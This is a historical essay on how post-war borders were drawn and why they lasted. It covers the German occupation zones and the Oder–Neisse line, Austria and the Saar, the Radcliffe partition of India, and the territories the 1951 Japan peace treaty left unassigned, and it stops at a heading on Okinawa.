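The eastern zone's boundary ran from Lübeck Bay south to Bavaria, following the borders of Mecklenburg, Hanover, Brunswick, Prussian Saxony, Anhalt and Thuringia. The *Protocol on Zones of Occupation and the Administration of "Greater Berlin"* (1944), reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, defines these borders as they stood after a German decree of June 1941. The drafters also considered population. Prussia was too big for any one zone, so they divided it by province.

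The planners used existing borders because they expected Germans to go on running the country under Allied supervision. Strang's *Allied Control Machinery in Germany during the period of Occupation* (1944) proposed a central Allied body that would use German officials and offices as far as possible. His draft *Terms of Surrender for Germany* (1944) told Germans to carry on all civilian activities until the Allies directed otherwise. He thought the last thing the Allies would want was to administer "a vast, hostile and bankrupt country" in detail. Following provincial borders kept each province's police, tax offices and food rationing under one commander instead of splitting them between two armies.

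Strang later recalled that he had assumed there would be a central German authority and free travel for Germans between zones, and had not expected the zones to be sealed off from one another. Matthews (1944), in *Partition of Germany*, reports from the British minutes that all three Allied leaders favoured some form of partition at Tehran. But Roosevelt's plan there had five German states, as Franklin (1963) notes in *Zonal Boundaries and Access to Berlin*, and bore little relation to the zones.

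At Potsdam the leaders agreed to treat Germany as a single economic unit and to create central German departments for finance, transport, communications, trade and industry. But they also agreed that the Soviet Union would take most of its reparations from its own zone, which gave the Soviets a reason to keep control of the zone's output. France, which had not been invited to Potsdam, then used its seat on the Allied Control Council to block the central departments. With no German authority above them, provincial officials answered to their zone commander.

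The western and Soviet zones had separate currencies from June 1948 and separate governments from 1949. East Germany closed the border in 1952 and built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Forming the zones from whole provinces had probably made the division easier, because each side already had working administrations from which to build a state.

Most of the boundary between the Soviet and western zones still separates German states today. One exception is at Amt Neuhaus, a district of Hanover on the far bank of the Elbe. The British handed it to the Soviet zone in 1945 because they could not easily reach it, and it rejoined Lower Saxony in 1993. Zone borders also shaped states in the west. The French zone, which the Allies carved out of the American and British zones in 1945, set the northern and eastern borders of Rhineland-Palatinate, as German History in Documents and Images' *Occupation Zones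 and States* shows.

### What the Potsdam conference decided about Poland

The European Advisory Commission had met more than eighty times by May 1945, according to Eden's answer to Parliament in Hansard (1945). The American, Soviet and British leaders bargained over the Oder–Neisse line for a few days at Potsdam. They formally gave Poland only temporary administration of the land east of it, but much else they agreed pointed to a permanent transfer.

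At Potsdam, the three Allied leaders called the land east of the Oder and Neisse "former German territories" and agreed not to treat it as part of the Soviet occupation zone, according to the protocol published by the US State Department. The 1944 protocol had placed the land in that zone, so the four-power Control Council would have had a say in its future. After Potsdam, Poland could govern and settle it without asking the council.

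The American and British governments reserved their legal position on Poland's western border. They promised to support the transfer of Königsberg, in East Prussia, to the Soviet Union at the peace conference, but made no such promise about the Oder–Neisse line. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, relied on this when he said in a speech at Stuttgart in September 1946 that the extent of Poland's gains was still undecided.

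The wording of the line was still unfinished on the last day of the Potsdam Conference. The draft ran it through the port of Swinemünde, which is now Polish, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to change this to "west of", according to minutes reproduced in *America at war!*. The final text didn't mention Stettin, a much larger port that lies mostly on the Oder's western bank. Soviet and Polish officials agreed between themselves in September 1945 to draw the border west of the city.

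The leaders also accepted that Germans still in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would have to move to Germany, in "an orderly and humane manner". They asked for a pause in expulsions while the Control Council worked out how many people each zone could take. That November the council planned for 3.5 million from Poland, 2 million to the Soviet zone and 1.5 million to the British. Poland would hardly have expelled the Germans from land it expected to give back, and the western powers had now agreed to help remove them.

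### The expulsions and the new population

About 9.6 million people lived in Germany's eastern territories in 1939. Several million fled the Soviet army in the last months of the war, and Polish troops drove out several hundred thousand more before the Potsdam conference ended. Under Polish administration, more than 3 million left between 1945 and 1950, many of them by train in 1946 and 1947. Only about a million prewar inhabitants remained, mostly people in Upper Silesia and Masuria whom the Polish authorities classed as Poles.

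About 12 million Germans fled or were forced out of east-central Europe. Estimates of how many died range from about half a million to more than 2 million. The highest figures come from subtracting one population estimate from another, so they include people whose fate nobody recorded. By 1950 West Germany had taken in almost 8 million of the survivors, who made up about a sixth of its population. East Germany had taken in more than 4 million, closer to a quarter of its population.

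Poland resettled the former German land quickly, and its 1950 census counted about 5.6 million people there. Around half had come from central Poland, and more than a quarter from the eastern Polish regions that the Soviet Union had annexed. The settlers from the east could not go home, so returning the land to Germany would have meant expelling many of them a second time.

### The treaties of 1950 to 1990

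Poland gained recognition of the Oder–Neisse line gradually, over four decades. Each agreement settled more than the last, but none before 1990 could bind a united Germany.

| Date | Agreement | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | Treaty between Poland and East Germany | The line was the state frontier between Germany and Poland | West Germany denied that East Germany could speak for Germans |
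| December 1970 | Treaty between Poland and West Germany | The line was Poland's western frontier, and neither side had territorial claims | It bound West Germany only |
| August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act, signed by 35 states | Europe's frontiers were inviolable | It was not legally binding and allowed peaceful change by agreement |
| September 1990 | "Two Plus Four" treaty between the two German states and the four occupying powers | United Germany would consist of East Germany, West Germany and Berlin, with no claims to other land | Germany still had to confirm the border in a treaty with Poland |
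| November 1990 | Treaty between Poland and united Germany | The existing border was final | Expellees' claims to lost property |

The 1970 treaty had more political than legal effect. Chancellor Willy Brandt accepted the Oder–Neisse line because West Germany could not improve its relations with eastern Europe while it claimed a quarter of Germany's 1937 territory. But his government told the western powers that the treaty did not affect their rights over Germany as a whole. When the West German parliament approved the treaty in 1972, it also passed a resolution stating that the final border still awaited a peace settlement. In 1973 the Constitutional Court held that the German Reich had never legally ceased to exist.

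West Germany also insisted on the Helsinki clause that allowed frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement, because it wanted to keep unification possible. The inner German border ended that way in 1990. The clause would also have allowed the Oder–Neisse line to move, but only with Poland's agreement.

Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, avoided a clear commitment on the Polish border in the winter of 1989–90, partly to keep expellees' votes. This worried the Polish government enough that it was in no hurry for Soviet troops to leave Poland. In June 1990 both German parliaments promised to accept the line, and Poland's foreign minister joined the Two Plus Four talks when they turned to the border in July. Some expellees kept trying to recover their property, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected one group's claim against Poland in 2008.

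### Why one line vanished and the other became permanent

Population transfer best explains the difference. In 1989 about 16 million Germans lived between the two lines and could ask to join West Germany. East of the Oder and Neisse, the German minority numbered only a few hundred thousand, mainly in Upper Silesia, among millions of Poles, most of whom had been born there.

The German claim to the land east of the Oder–Neisse line survived the expulsions, which moved the people who held it into West Germany, where they could vote. A party for expellees won almost 6 per cent of the vote in 1953 and joined the government. In 1951 about four in five West Germans told the Allensbach polling institute that Germany should not accept the line. By the early 1970s most were willing to accept it. By then expellees had found work in a fast-growing economy and their children had grown up in the west,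 so fewer people had any practical wish to return.

Outside guarantees explain why the inner German border and the Oder–Neisse line both lasted until 1989. They explain less well what happened next, because the inner German border had the stronger guarantee but disappeared. The Soviet Union kept more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and had used tanks against an uprising there in June 1953. When Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force to save the East German government, the border opened within weeks and was gone within a year. The Oder–Neisse line also lost Soviet protection, but France had publicly accepted it since 1959, and in 1990 all four former occupying powers wanted it confirmed as part of unification.

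Popular demand was decisive in ending the inner German border. In East Germany's free election of March 1990, parties that favoured unification won about three-quarters of the vote. But strikers had called for free elections throughout Germany in 1953 without success, so popular demand could prevail only if the Soviet government did not suppress it. Population transfer also affected demand, because it had removed most of the people who might have called for unification in Breslau or Stettin. If they had stayed, the four powers might still have insisted on the Polish border in 1990, but they would have had to overrule a majority of the people living east of it.

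### Austria and the Saar

A July 1945 agreement also divided Austria into four zones, but Austria never became two countries. The Allies had promised in 1943 to restore its independence, and Strang's surrender terms already set it apart from Germany. In one respect, its prospects for staying united looked worse than Germany's. According to Winant (1945), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State*, Strang pointed out that the plans for Germany assumed central agencies, while Austria had none.

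In Austria, the Soviet Union installed a provisional government in April 1945, and at Potsdam it asked the other three occupying powers to extend that government's authority to the whole country. They recognised it in October, and it held elections in November. From June 1946 most Austrian laws took effect after 31 days unless all four occupiers objected, so one occupier could no longer block an ordinary law. In Germany, the Control Council could act only if all four agreed, and when one objected, each zone could set its own policy.

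Austria had a single government, so no Austrian politicians depended on keeping a zone separate, as the rulers of the two Germanies and the two Koreas did. The occupation still lasted ten years. It ended with the State Treaty of May 1955, after the Soviet government decided that it preferred a neutral Austria to keeping its zone. Austria had to pay for the return of oilfields and other assets that the Soviet Union had seized.

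The Saar is a closer comparison with the Polish border. Like Upper Silesia, it was a German coal district that a neighbour wanted to keep. France separated it from the rest of its zone in 1946, joined it to the French economy and gave it its own government, but left its people in place. In October 1955 about two-thirds of the voters rejected a plan to put the Saar under a European statute. France accepted the result in return for coal and a canal on the Moselle, and the Saar joined West Germany on 1 January 1957. France probably gave way because it needed West Germany as a partner, and it could not easily ignore a vote it had agreed to hold.

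Article 23 of West Germany's constitution let other parts of Germany join. The Saar joined under it, as did East Germany in 1990. The Two Plus Four treaty then required Germany to remove anything in its constitution that implied further claims, and Germany repealed the article so that no other territory could follow.

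## The partition of British India and the Radcliffe Line

The line that divided British India in 1947 was part of a decolonization settlement, not a peace with a defeated enemy. Britain hurried the settlement because the war had left it too weak to keep governing India. Leaning's *Response to Partition in the Punjab* describes how only about 90,000 British nationals lived among some 300 million people and depended on Indian officials, police and soldiers. When the commander-in-chief in India asked for three more British brigades in January 1946, London refused because its forces were too depleted. Attlee's government also wanted money for social reform at home, and Britain already owed India large sterling debts from the war, which had worried British delegates at Bretton Woods.

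### From June 1948 to August 1947

The Indian National Congress, led by Jawaharlal Nehru and Vallabhbhai Patel, wanted to inherit a united India, while the Muslim League under Muhammad Ali Jinnah wanted a separate Muslim state, Pakistan. In 1946 a British mission proposed a loose federation that might have satisfied both, but Congress withdrew its initial acceptance, and the League then withdrew too. The League called a day of protest for 16 August 1946. It turned into mass killing in Calcutta, and riots spread across northern India over the following year.

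On 20 February 1947, Attlee announced the June 1948 deadline and replaced the viceroy, Lord Wavell, whom ministers thought defeatist, with Lord Mountbatten. Mountbatten soon concluded that the parties would not share a government. On 3 June Attlee told Parliament that Britain would transfer power "this year" (Hansard, 1947). Mountbatten named 15 August at a press conference the next day. Both parties had pressed for an early date, and British officials wanted to leave before the killing reached British residents.

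Attlee's statement also set out how the two largest mixed provinces, Punjab and Bengal, could be split. Their legislators would meet in two groups, one from the Muslim-majority districts and one from the rest, and a simple majority of either group could divide the province. In June the group from the non-Muslim-majority districts in each province voted for division, which left less than eight weeks to draw a border.

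### Two commissions and one chairman

Cyril Radcliffe, a London barrister, chaired a boundary commission for each province. He had never been to India, and the party leaders took this as a sign that he would be impartial. *The 1947 Partition* (Chester, 2002) finds that he apparently learned of the 15 August deadline only after he arrived on 8 July. He protested, but Mountbatten, Nehru and Jinnah all insisted on it.

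Each commission also had four judges, two chosen by Congress and two by the League. None of them knew the established methods of drawing a boundary. The Punjab judges heard arguments in Lahore from 21 to 31 July, according to the Encyclopaedia of Sikhism. Radcliffe read the transcripts instead of attending, because the Bengal commission was sitting at the same time. When the judges split along party lines, he had to decide alone. The Indian Independence Act had allowed for this by defining each award as the chairman's decision.

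The commissions had to find the "contiguous majority areas of Muslims and non-Muslims" and take into account "other factors". Nobody defined an area, so it could mean a district, a village or anything in between. Nobody listed the other factors, but many people took them to mean the claims of the Sikhs, who had holy places and valuable farmland on both sides of any likely line.

Attlee's statement had made the 1941 census authoritative for the population of each district. The census was a poor basis for a border. Officials had carried it out in wartime and left many tables unfinished, and its commissioner wrote that people in the more divided areas saw the enumerators as "the ready tools of faction". *The Big March* (Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian, 2008) uses the 1931 census instead because of doubts about the 1941 figures. In 1947 Congress argued that the figures were unreliable and that other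 factors should therefore count for more, while the League accepted the figures and wanted the commission to all but ignore the other factors.

Radcliffe followed existing administrative boundaries where he could. In Punjab he specified that these boundaries, not the rivers beside them, were the border. The line passed between Lahore, which went to Pakistan, and Amritsar, which went to India. Mountbatten came to want the boundary awards delayed until after the independence ceremonies, but Radcliffe refused and submitted them on 12 August. Mountbatten held them back himself, showed them to the Indian and Pakistani leaders on 16 August and published them on the 17th.

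### Ferozepur and Mountbatten's influence

The district of Ferozepur, on the Sutlej river in Punjab, shows how the criteria conflicted. Muslims made up less than half of its population, so a count by district would have placed all of it in India. But two of its tehsils (subdistricts) had Muslim majorities and lay across the river from Muslim-majority land, so a count by tehsil would have placed them in Pakistan.

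The canals made the border harder to draw. The headworks at Ferozepur, the gates that directed river water into canals, supplied land on both sides of the future border. Whichever country got them would control water that farmers in the other country needed.

On 8 August Mountbatten's private secretary, George Abell, sent the governor of Punjab, Evan Jenkins, a preliminary description of the border. It put the Ferozepur area and its headworks in Pakistan. According to *The Reminiscences of Zafrulla Khan*, Radcliffe's secretary, Christopher Beaumont, had prepared the material behind it, a map showing the line and a village-by-village description. Four days later, the final award gave the area to India. Radcliffe wrote that in this case disruption to railways and water systems ought "to displace the primary claim of contiguous majorities", and he hoped the two countries would control the canals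 jointly.

Pakistanis concluded that Nehru and Mountbatten had made Radcliffe change the line. In 1992 Beaumont supported this charge, saying that Radcliffe had altered the line after a lunch with Mountbatten from which Beaumont was excluded. Radcliffe destroyed his papers, so his reasons will probably never be known for certain. He may have changed the line for the reasons he gave, since there was a serious case for keeping the canal system on one side. But the change came late, and Beaumont was well placed to know about it. Chester thinks Mountbatten may well have influenced the award and would not be surprised if he had, since Radcliffe was in effect a barrister working for a client.

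Economic arguments could also help Pakistan. In Bengal, Radcliffe gave it the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where only 3 per cent of the people were Muslim, apparently because the area's trade depended on the port of Chittagong.

### Displacement and deaths

By 1951 about 14.5 million people had moved into India, Pakistan or what is now Bangladesh because of partition. This is the firmer of the two main figures in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, because the 1951 censuses asked people whether they had moved for that reason. No census counted the people who had left, so the study estimates them from changes in each district's religious minority, meaning Muslims in India and Hindus and Sikhs in Pakistan:

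Departures = *M*₁₉₃₁ × (1 + *kg*) − *M*₁₉₅₁

Here *M* is the size of the minority in each census, *g* is the growth of the majority from 1931 to 1951, leaving out migrants, and *k* is the ratio of minority to majority growth between 1901 and 1921. Suppose a district in India had 100,000 Muslims in 1931 and an expected growth of 100 per cent, which would give 200,000 in 1951. If the 1951 census found only 50,000, an estimated 150,000 had left.

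Over all districts this comes to 17.9 million departures, which leaves 3.4 million people "missing". Most of them probably died, but the total also includes people who moved to other countries and children who would have been born without partition. The total is sensitive to error because it is the difference between two large numbers. If departures were 5 per cent lower, the number missing would fall by about a quarter.

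The estimates are weakest in Bengal, where a famine in 1943 killed so many people that its probable effect is visible in the population figures (Hill, Seltzer and colleagues, *The partition of India*, 2005). In Punjab, Bharadwaj and colleagues find a little over 2 million people missing, or about 16 per cent of those who left, and the proportion is almost the same for Muslims as for Hindus and Sikhs. Another census study they cite puts the Punjab figure at 2.2 to 2.9 million.

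Estimates of deaths made without the census are much lower, and Virdee compares several in *Violence, Migration and the Making of the Refugee*. Penderel Moon, a British civil servant, thought no more than 200,000 people had died, and Mountbatten put the maximum at 250,000. G. D. Khosla, an Indian judge who led a government inquiry, estimated 200,000 to 250,000 deaths among non-Muslims and assumed that about as many Muslims had died. The historian Patrick French puts the total at close to a million. Virdee notes that British writers have tended to give low figures and Indian nationalists high ones. Rioters destroyed many police records, and killings are hard to separate from deaths by hunger and disease on the road. Attackers also raped or abducted an estimated 75,000 women.

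Chester's range of 500,000 to a million deaths seems reasonable. Mountbatten's figure is hard to reconcile with the censuses if it is meant to cover all deaths. The estimate of departures along the Punjab border would have to be about 14 per cent too high for only 250,000 people to be missing there.

### The line, the delay and the collapse of policing

The exact position of the line probably caused only a small part of the killing. The decision to divide Punjab at all mattered more, since any likely line would have split the Sikhs between two countries. Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs lived so close together there that no border could have separated them neatly, and Chester doubts that a different one would have been much better. In her later book, *Borders and conflict in South Asia*, she blames flaws in the wider process of partition. The violence was well under way before Radcliffe arrived.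 The Rawalpindi area had about 40,000 refugees by the end of March 1947, and Delhi had 70,000 by late June.

The delay in publishing the awards is harder to defend. On 30 July, Jenkins had asked for advance notice, writing that "even a few hours would be better than none". The Viceroy's adviser V. P. Menon warned that early publication could disrupt the independence ceremonies, according to *Transfer of Power*, an article on India's constitutional history. Mountbatten gave a similar reason in public, but Chester finds from the minutes of Mountbatten's staff meeting that he mainly wanted to keep the British from appearing responsible for the disorder that would follow. For two days after independence, people near the border did not know which country they lived in. Both flags flew in some places, and some Pakistani officials started work in districts that turned out to be Indian.

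Publishing the boundary award on 12 August would have helped, but probably not much. Chester thinks that officials would still have had too little time to prepare, and the armed groups would have had the same notice as the police. Bengal's boundary commission had the same chairman, deadline and delay in publication, but there was far less killing in Bengal that August, so secrecy alone cannot explain the killing in Punjab.

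Punjab differed partly because its policing failed so completely. The League, Hindu nationalists and Sikh parties all had private militias there, and many soldiers had recently come home from the war. *The Transfer of Power 1942–7* (Mansergh and Moon) includes Jenkins's reports that the police in Lahore and Amritsar were unreliable. A Boundary Force of Indian and Pakistani troops, drawn from the same communities that were fighting, began work on 1 August. On 12 August Jenkins reported that it was "not adequate to present and future tasks", and by the end of the month the two governments had disbanded it.

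The collapse of policing was probably the largest cause of the deaths, and the short timetable made that collapse worse. The governments were dividing the police and the army just when they most needed both. It is less clear that keeping to the original deadline of June 1948 would have saved lives. Officials could have used the time to mark the border and move people under guard, but in February 1947 Wavell was warning London that Britain's power to influence events was "rapidly diminishing".

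### Why the border lasted

In July 1947 the leaders of the two future states promised to accept the boundary awards, whatever they contained. When the leaders saw the awards on 16 August, both sides objected furiously but agreed to publish them unchanged. After that, neither government could challenge the line without inviting claims to land it had already received, and each had an army to defend its side.

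In Punjab the population soon changed to match the border, much as it did east of the Oder–Neisse line. Amritsar district had more than half a million Muslims in 1931 and about 4,000 in 1951. The change in Bengal was much smaller.

| Area | Minority | Share of population in 1931 | Share in 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Punjab | Muslims | 30% | 1.8% |
| Pakistani Punjab | Hindus and Sikhs | 22% | 0.2% |
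| West Bengal, India | Muslims | 30% | 19% |
| East Bengal, now Bangladesh | Hindus | About 30% | 22% |

The Bengal border lasted too, so separating the populations was not essential to a border's survival. In 1971 East Bengal, by then called East Pakistan, broke away from Pakistan with the Indian army's help and became Bangladesh, which kept the existing border with India. Most people on both sides spoke Bengali, but neither government tried to reunite the province, and Indian troops left in March 1972.

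The wars between India and Pakistan are perhaps the best evidence that it mattered whether both states recognised a border. In 1965 and 1971 their armies captured land across the Punjab border, and returned it after both wars. Under the 1972 agreement, they also withdrew to the recognised border elsewhere, but in Kashmir, where they had only a ceasefire line, each country kept most of the land it had taken.

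### The enclave exchange of 2015

The largest negotiated correction to the Bengal border came 68 years after partition, on 1 August 2015, when India and Bangladesh exchanged 162 enclaves, small pieces of one country surrounded by the other. The enclaves predated Radcliffe's line. They began in the eighteenth century as scattered landholdings of the rulers of Cooch Behar and the Mughal empire, and became parts of different countries after partition. Their residents often could not reach a school, a hospital or a police station in their own country without crossing the border illegally.

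India and Pakistan first agreed on an exchange of territory in 1958, but in 1960 India's Supreme Court held that giving up territory required a constitutional amendment. India and Bangladesh made a new agreement in 1974, which Bangladesh ratified that year, but the Indian parliament did not pass the necessary amendment until May 2015.

In the exchange of enclaves, Bangladesh received 111 with about 17,000 acres, and India received 51 with about 7,000. More than 50,000 residents could choose which country to belong to, and fewer than a thousand moved. India lost land overall, but the areas were small and it had never been able to govern most of them. The exchange also didn't change the rest of the border.

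### Kashmir and the border in 2026

The awards did not cover Kashmir, one of several hundred princely states whose rulers had their own treaties with Britain and could join either country. Its Hindu ruler, who governed a mainly Muslim population, had not chosen by the time Britain left. After armed tribesmen invaded from Pakistan in October 1947, he joined India, and the two countries went to war. The ceasefire line of 1949 became the Line of Control in 1972, but India and Pakistan have never agreed to make it an international border.

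Many Pakistanis connect the Kashmir dispute to Radcliffe because he gave India most of Gurdaspur, a district with a narrow Muslim majority on the way to Kashmir. He probably did not do so to give India a route. Wavell had already placed Gurdaspur in India in an outline of early 1946, because it lay next to the Sikh holy city of Amritsar. Dividing the district strictly by tehsil would still have given India the part nearest Kashmir, though not the railway to that part. There was also no all-weather road in 1947, so India sent its first troops by air.

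As of December 2026, Radcliffe's line is still the border in Punjab, but relations between India and Pakistan are poor. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India closed the main crossing at Attari and suspended the 1960 treaty that had settled most of the dispute over Punjab's canals. The two countries fought for four days that May with missiles, drones and aircraft, but neither army tried to take land across the Punjab border.

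## The 1951 peace treaty with Japan and the territories it left undecided

The Allies signed a peace treaty with Japan in 1951, six years after it surrendered, but the treaty did not name an owner for several territories. By 1947, American officials had written drafts that named the owners, so the gaps came more from postponement than from haste. Cyril Radcliffe, by contrast, had about five weeks to divide two Indian provinces, and his awards clearly defined the border.

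### What Articles 2 and 3 settled

Under Article 2 of the treaty ("The World and Japan" Database, 1951), Japan "renounces all right, title and claim" to Taiwan (then usually called Formosa), the Kuril Islands and southern Sakhalin. It also gave up the Spratly and Paracel Islands in the South China Sea. The treaty did not specify who would receive any of these territories. For Micronesia, however, Japan accepted a 1947 UN Security Council decision that had already made the United States trustee.

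The treaty was also vague about the limits of the territories Japan gave up. It did not define the Kurils, and Japan now maintains that the name excludes the islands nearest to Hokkaido: Etorofu, Kunashiri, Shikotan and the Habomai group. In the clause on Korea, Japan recognised Korean independence and gave up three named islands, but the clause did not mention the two islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima.

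In Article 3, Japan agreed to support any American proposal to place the Ryukyu Islands, including Okinawa, under UN trusteeship, but it did not renounce them. The United States could govern the islands with full powers in the meantime, and it never made the proposal. John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told the delegates that Japan kept "residual sovereignty". According to *John Foster Dulles's Speech at the San Francisco Peace Conference* (1951), this was a compromise between Allies who wanted the islands to become American and others who wanted them returned to Japan.

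### How the recipients disappeared from the drafts

The early American drafts were long and precise, with lines of latitude and longitude and lists of small islands. Tsukamoto's *The Four Northern Islands and the San Francisco Peace Treaty* quotes the provisions on the Kurils from sixteen drafts and memoranda. Hara's *Cold War Frontiers in the Asia-Pacific* (2006) also traces how the provisions on Taiwan and Dokdo changed.

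| Draft | Taiwan | Kuril Islands | Dokdo/Takeshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, March 1947 | To China | To the Soviet Union | To Korea |
| US, October 1949 | To China | To the Soviet Union, except the four nearest Hokkaido | To Korea |
| US, late December 1949 | To China | To the Soviet Union, except Shikotan and the Habomais | To Japan |
| US, September 1950 | Four powers to decide, or the UN | Four powers to decide, or the UN | Not mentioned |
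| US, March 1951 | No recipient | To the Soviet Union, if it signed | Not mentioned |
| UK, April 1951 | To China | To the Soviet Union | Outside Japan's boundary |
| US–UK, June 1951 | No recipient | No recipient | Not mentioned |

State Department officials changed their position on the southern Kurils five times between March 1947 and December 1949. Dulles took over the drafting in 1950 and replaced their drafts with much shorter ones. He first proposed that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China decide the future of Taiwan, southern Sakhalin and the Kurils. If they failed to agree within a year, the question would go to the UN General Assembly. Hara writes that the Americans dropped the UN formula when the Korean War turned against them.

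Britain still wanted Japan to cede Taiwan to China, as its April draft in the UK National Archives shows. Britain and the United States could not agree on this, so the *Joint United States/United Kingdom Draft of a Japanese Peace Treaty* (1951) put the wording on Taiwan in square brackets, but gave the Kurils to the Soviet Union. Canada worried that others would accuse the Allies of treating territories unequally and proposed naming no recipients, which the June draft did.

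According to a report by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, Australia asked the United States in 1950 what would happen to the small islands that the American treaty proposal left out, and received informal, nonbinding answers.

### The governments that did not sign

In 1947 the United States proposed a preliminary conference of the eleven governments on the Far Eastern Commission. The Soviet Union insisted on using the Council of Foreign Ministers, where it would have had a veto, and the plan stalled. The Allies all then recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government as the government of China, and a treaty signed that year would probably have named China as the recipient of Taiwan.

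By 1951 there were two Chinese governments. Britain recognised the Communist one in Beijing and the United States recognised Chiang's, now in Taiwan, so they invited neither to the peace conference. The Allies did not invite North or South Korea either. South Korea wanted to sign, but the Allies did not count it as an Allied power, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The signing of the San Francisco Peace Treaty* explains.

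The Soviet Union attended the peace conference. Its foreign ministry thought the public might take a refusal as a sign that Moscow did not want normal relations with Japan, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram, Soviet Foreign Ministry to N. V. Roshchin (Soviet Ambassador in Beijing)* (1951). There, Andrei Gromyko proposed amendments that would have given Taiwan, the Spratlys and the Paracels to Beijing, and the Kurils to the Soviet Union. The conference did not take them up, and the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia refused to sign the treaty.

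India and Burma stayed away. Burma objected that the treaty provided too little in reparations, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1951). India objected to American troops remaining in Japan and to the proposed trusteeship over the Ryukyus. It also wanted the treaty to confirm the Kurils as Soviet and return Taiwan to China. The Americans replied that agreement on Taiwan was impossible at the time and that its status would depend on later negotiations (Papers Past's *U.S. Reply to India*).

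Forty-eight Allied countries signed the peace treaty with Japan on 8 September 1951, but China, Korea and the Soviet Union, Japan's main opponents in the later disputes, did not. Article 25 denied the treaty's benefits to most countries that had not signed it, so the Soviet Union could not use Japan's renunciation of the Kurils as proof of its own title, though it already held the islands.

### Cold War design or failure to agree

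Hara argues that the vagueness was deliberate. After the Communist victory in China, American planners wanted to keep Japan in the western camp, and territorial quarrels would help separate it from its communist neighbours. The disputed islands lie along the defence line that Secretary of State Dean Acheson announced in January 1950, and Hara compares them to wedges. Dulles, however, told the conference that naming a recipient for every territory would have been "neater", but that there were "no agreed answers" and Japan would have had to wait for peace while the Allies quarrelled.

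Some of the American papers support Hara. In a commentary on the October 1949 draft, officials doubted that Moscow would give up the four southern islands but recommended asking for them anyway, because the request would create goodwill in Japan toward the United States and a refusal would create ill will toward the Soviet Union. This was plainly a plan to drive Japan and the Soviet Union apart. But it required a clear claim for Japan, not a vague clause, and the officials changed their minds within three weeks. They feared being accused of bad faith, because Roosevelt had promised Stalin the Kurils at Yalta and the United States was itself keeping the Ryukyus.

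The timing also makes it unlikely that the territories were left undecided under a single plan. In October 1949, before Acheson's speech and the Korean War, officials had already written that the treaty should name no recipient for the Kurils if the Soviet Union did not sign. Yet in May 1951, more than ten months into the war, the United States was still willing to name the Soviet Union as the recipient. The offer committed it to little, since it would lapse if the Soviet Union did not sign, but a government that wanted the treaty to be vague had no need to make it.

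Dulles's explanation works best for Taiwan, where the disagreement with Britain was well documented. It was still a Cold War disagreement, because the Americans would not hand the island to a Communist government. Hara's explanation is stronger for the Spratlys. American wartime planners had considered Chinese ownership, and she finds that the final text named no owner mainly to keep China from getting the islands. Neither explanation fits Dokdo very well, because a quarrel between Japan and South Korea did little for the United States unless it expected South Korea to fall to the Communists.

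The treaty probably had to leave some territories undecided to be signed in 1951, and the Americans later found this useful. In 1956 Japan's foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, was close to a compromise with Moscow that would have left Etorofu and Kunashiri under Soviet control. Dulles, by then Secretary of State, warned him that the United States might keep Okinawa if he accepted. Dulles relied on Article 26, which entitled the treaty's signatories to any better terms that Japan gave another country. On his reading, if the Soviet Union got full title to islands Japan had claimed, the United States could ask for the same in the Ryukyus.

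### Why the disputes over the islands have lasted

Because the treaty left ownership of these territories undecided, each government can claim that the text supports it, or at least does not count against it. The government that holds a territory stays in place and has little reason to go to court, where it might lose the land and would gain only recognition it does not need. The challenger would like a hearing but usually cannot force one, and it can keep its claim alive with very little effort. Hara (2012), in *The San Francisco Peace Treaty and Frontier Problems in the Regional Order*, adds that decades of repetition have turned the claims into matters of national prestige.

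Japan changed its reading of the treaty's Kuril clause. In October 1951 a senior Foreign Ministry official told parliament that the Kurils Japan had renounced included Etorofu and Kunashiri. By 1956 the government said they did not. Tsukamoto thinks the drafting history is consistent with this later view, but that is generous to Japan. According to the commentary on the last draft of 1949, there was no sound legal reason to exclude the two islands from the Kurils, though there was one for excluding Shikotan and the Habomais.

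Russia's position is that the Allies assigned the whole Kuril chain to the Soviet Union at Yalta, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. The US State Department records that when the US Senate approved ratification of the treaty in March 1952, it declared that nothing in the text favoured the Soviet claim.

In their Joint Declaration of October 1956, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed that Japan would receive Shikotan and the Habomais after a peace treaty, but they never concluded one. Soviet authorities had already deported the roughly 17,000 Japanese who lived on the four islands, so, as in Breslau and Stettin, no prewar population remained to ask for the territory's return. Russia, which still governs all four islands, amended its constitution in 2020 to ban ceding territory and broke off the peace talks in March 2022 over Japan's sanctions.

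Dokdo shows how much possession matters. In July 1951 South Korea asked the Americans to name the islets in the treaty. Dean Rusk, who had helped choose the 38th parallel and was by then an Assistant Secretary of State, replied in August that they had apparently never been treated as Korean. The Americans did not publish his letter or add his view to the treaty. Japan argues that it kept any territory that the treaty's clause on Korea did not name. South Korea answers that the three islands it names were only examples, since Korea has thousands. South Korea has kept guards on Dokdo since the 1950s and refused Japan's proposals in 1954 and 1962 to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

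Japan controls the uninhabited Senkaku Islands (Diaoyu to China) near Taiwan and denies that there is any dispute over them, much as South Korea does with the islands it holds.

No single government could take everything Japan had left behind in the South China Sea. China, Taiwan and Vietnam claim all the Spratlys, while Malaysia, the Philippines and Brunei claim some of them, as Hara describes. All these claimants except Brunei now occupy some of the Spratlys. China has held all the Paracels since it drove out South Vietnamese forces in 1974. New rules on the law of the sea then made the islands more valuable, because owning an island can bring rights to the fish and oil around it.

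The Philippines brought a case against China without China's consent, and in 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected most of China's claims to the waters around the Spratly Islands. The tribunal had no power to decide who owned the islands. China ignored the ruling and kept its bases, several of them on artificial islands it had built. As of late 2026, the Spratlys remain divided among their occupiers.

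### Why Okinawa was returned

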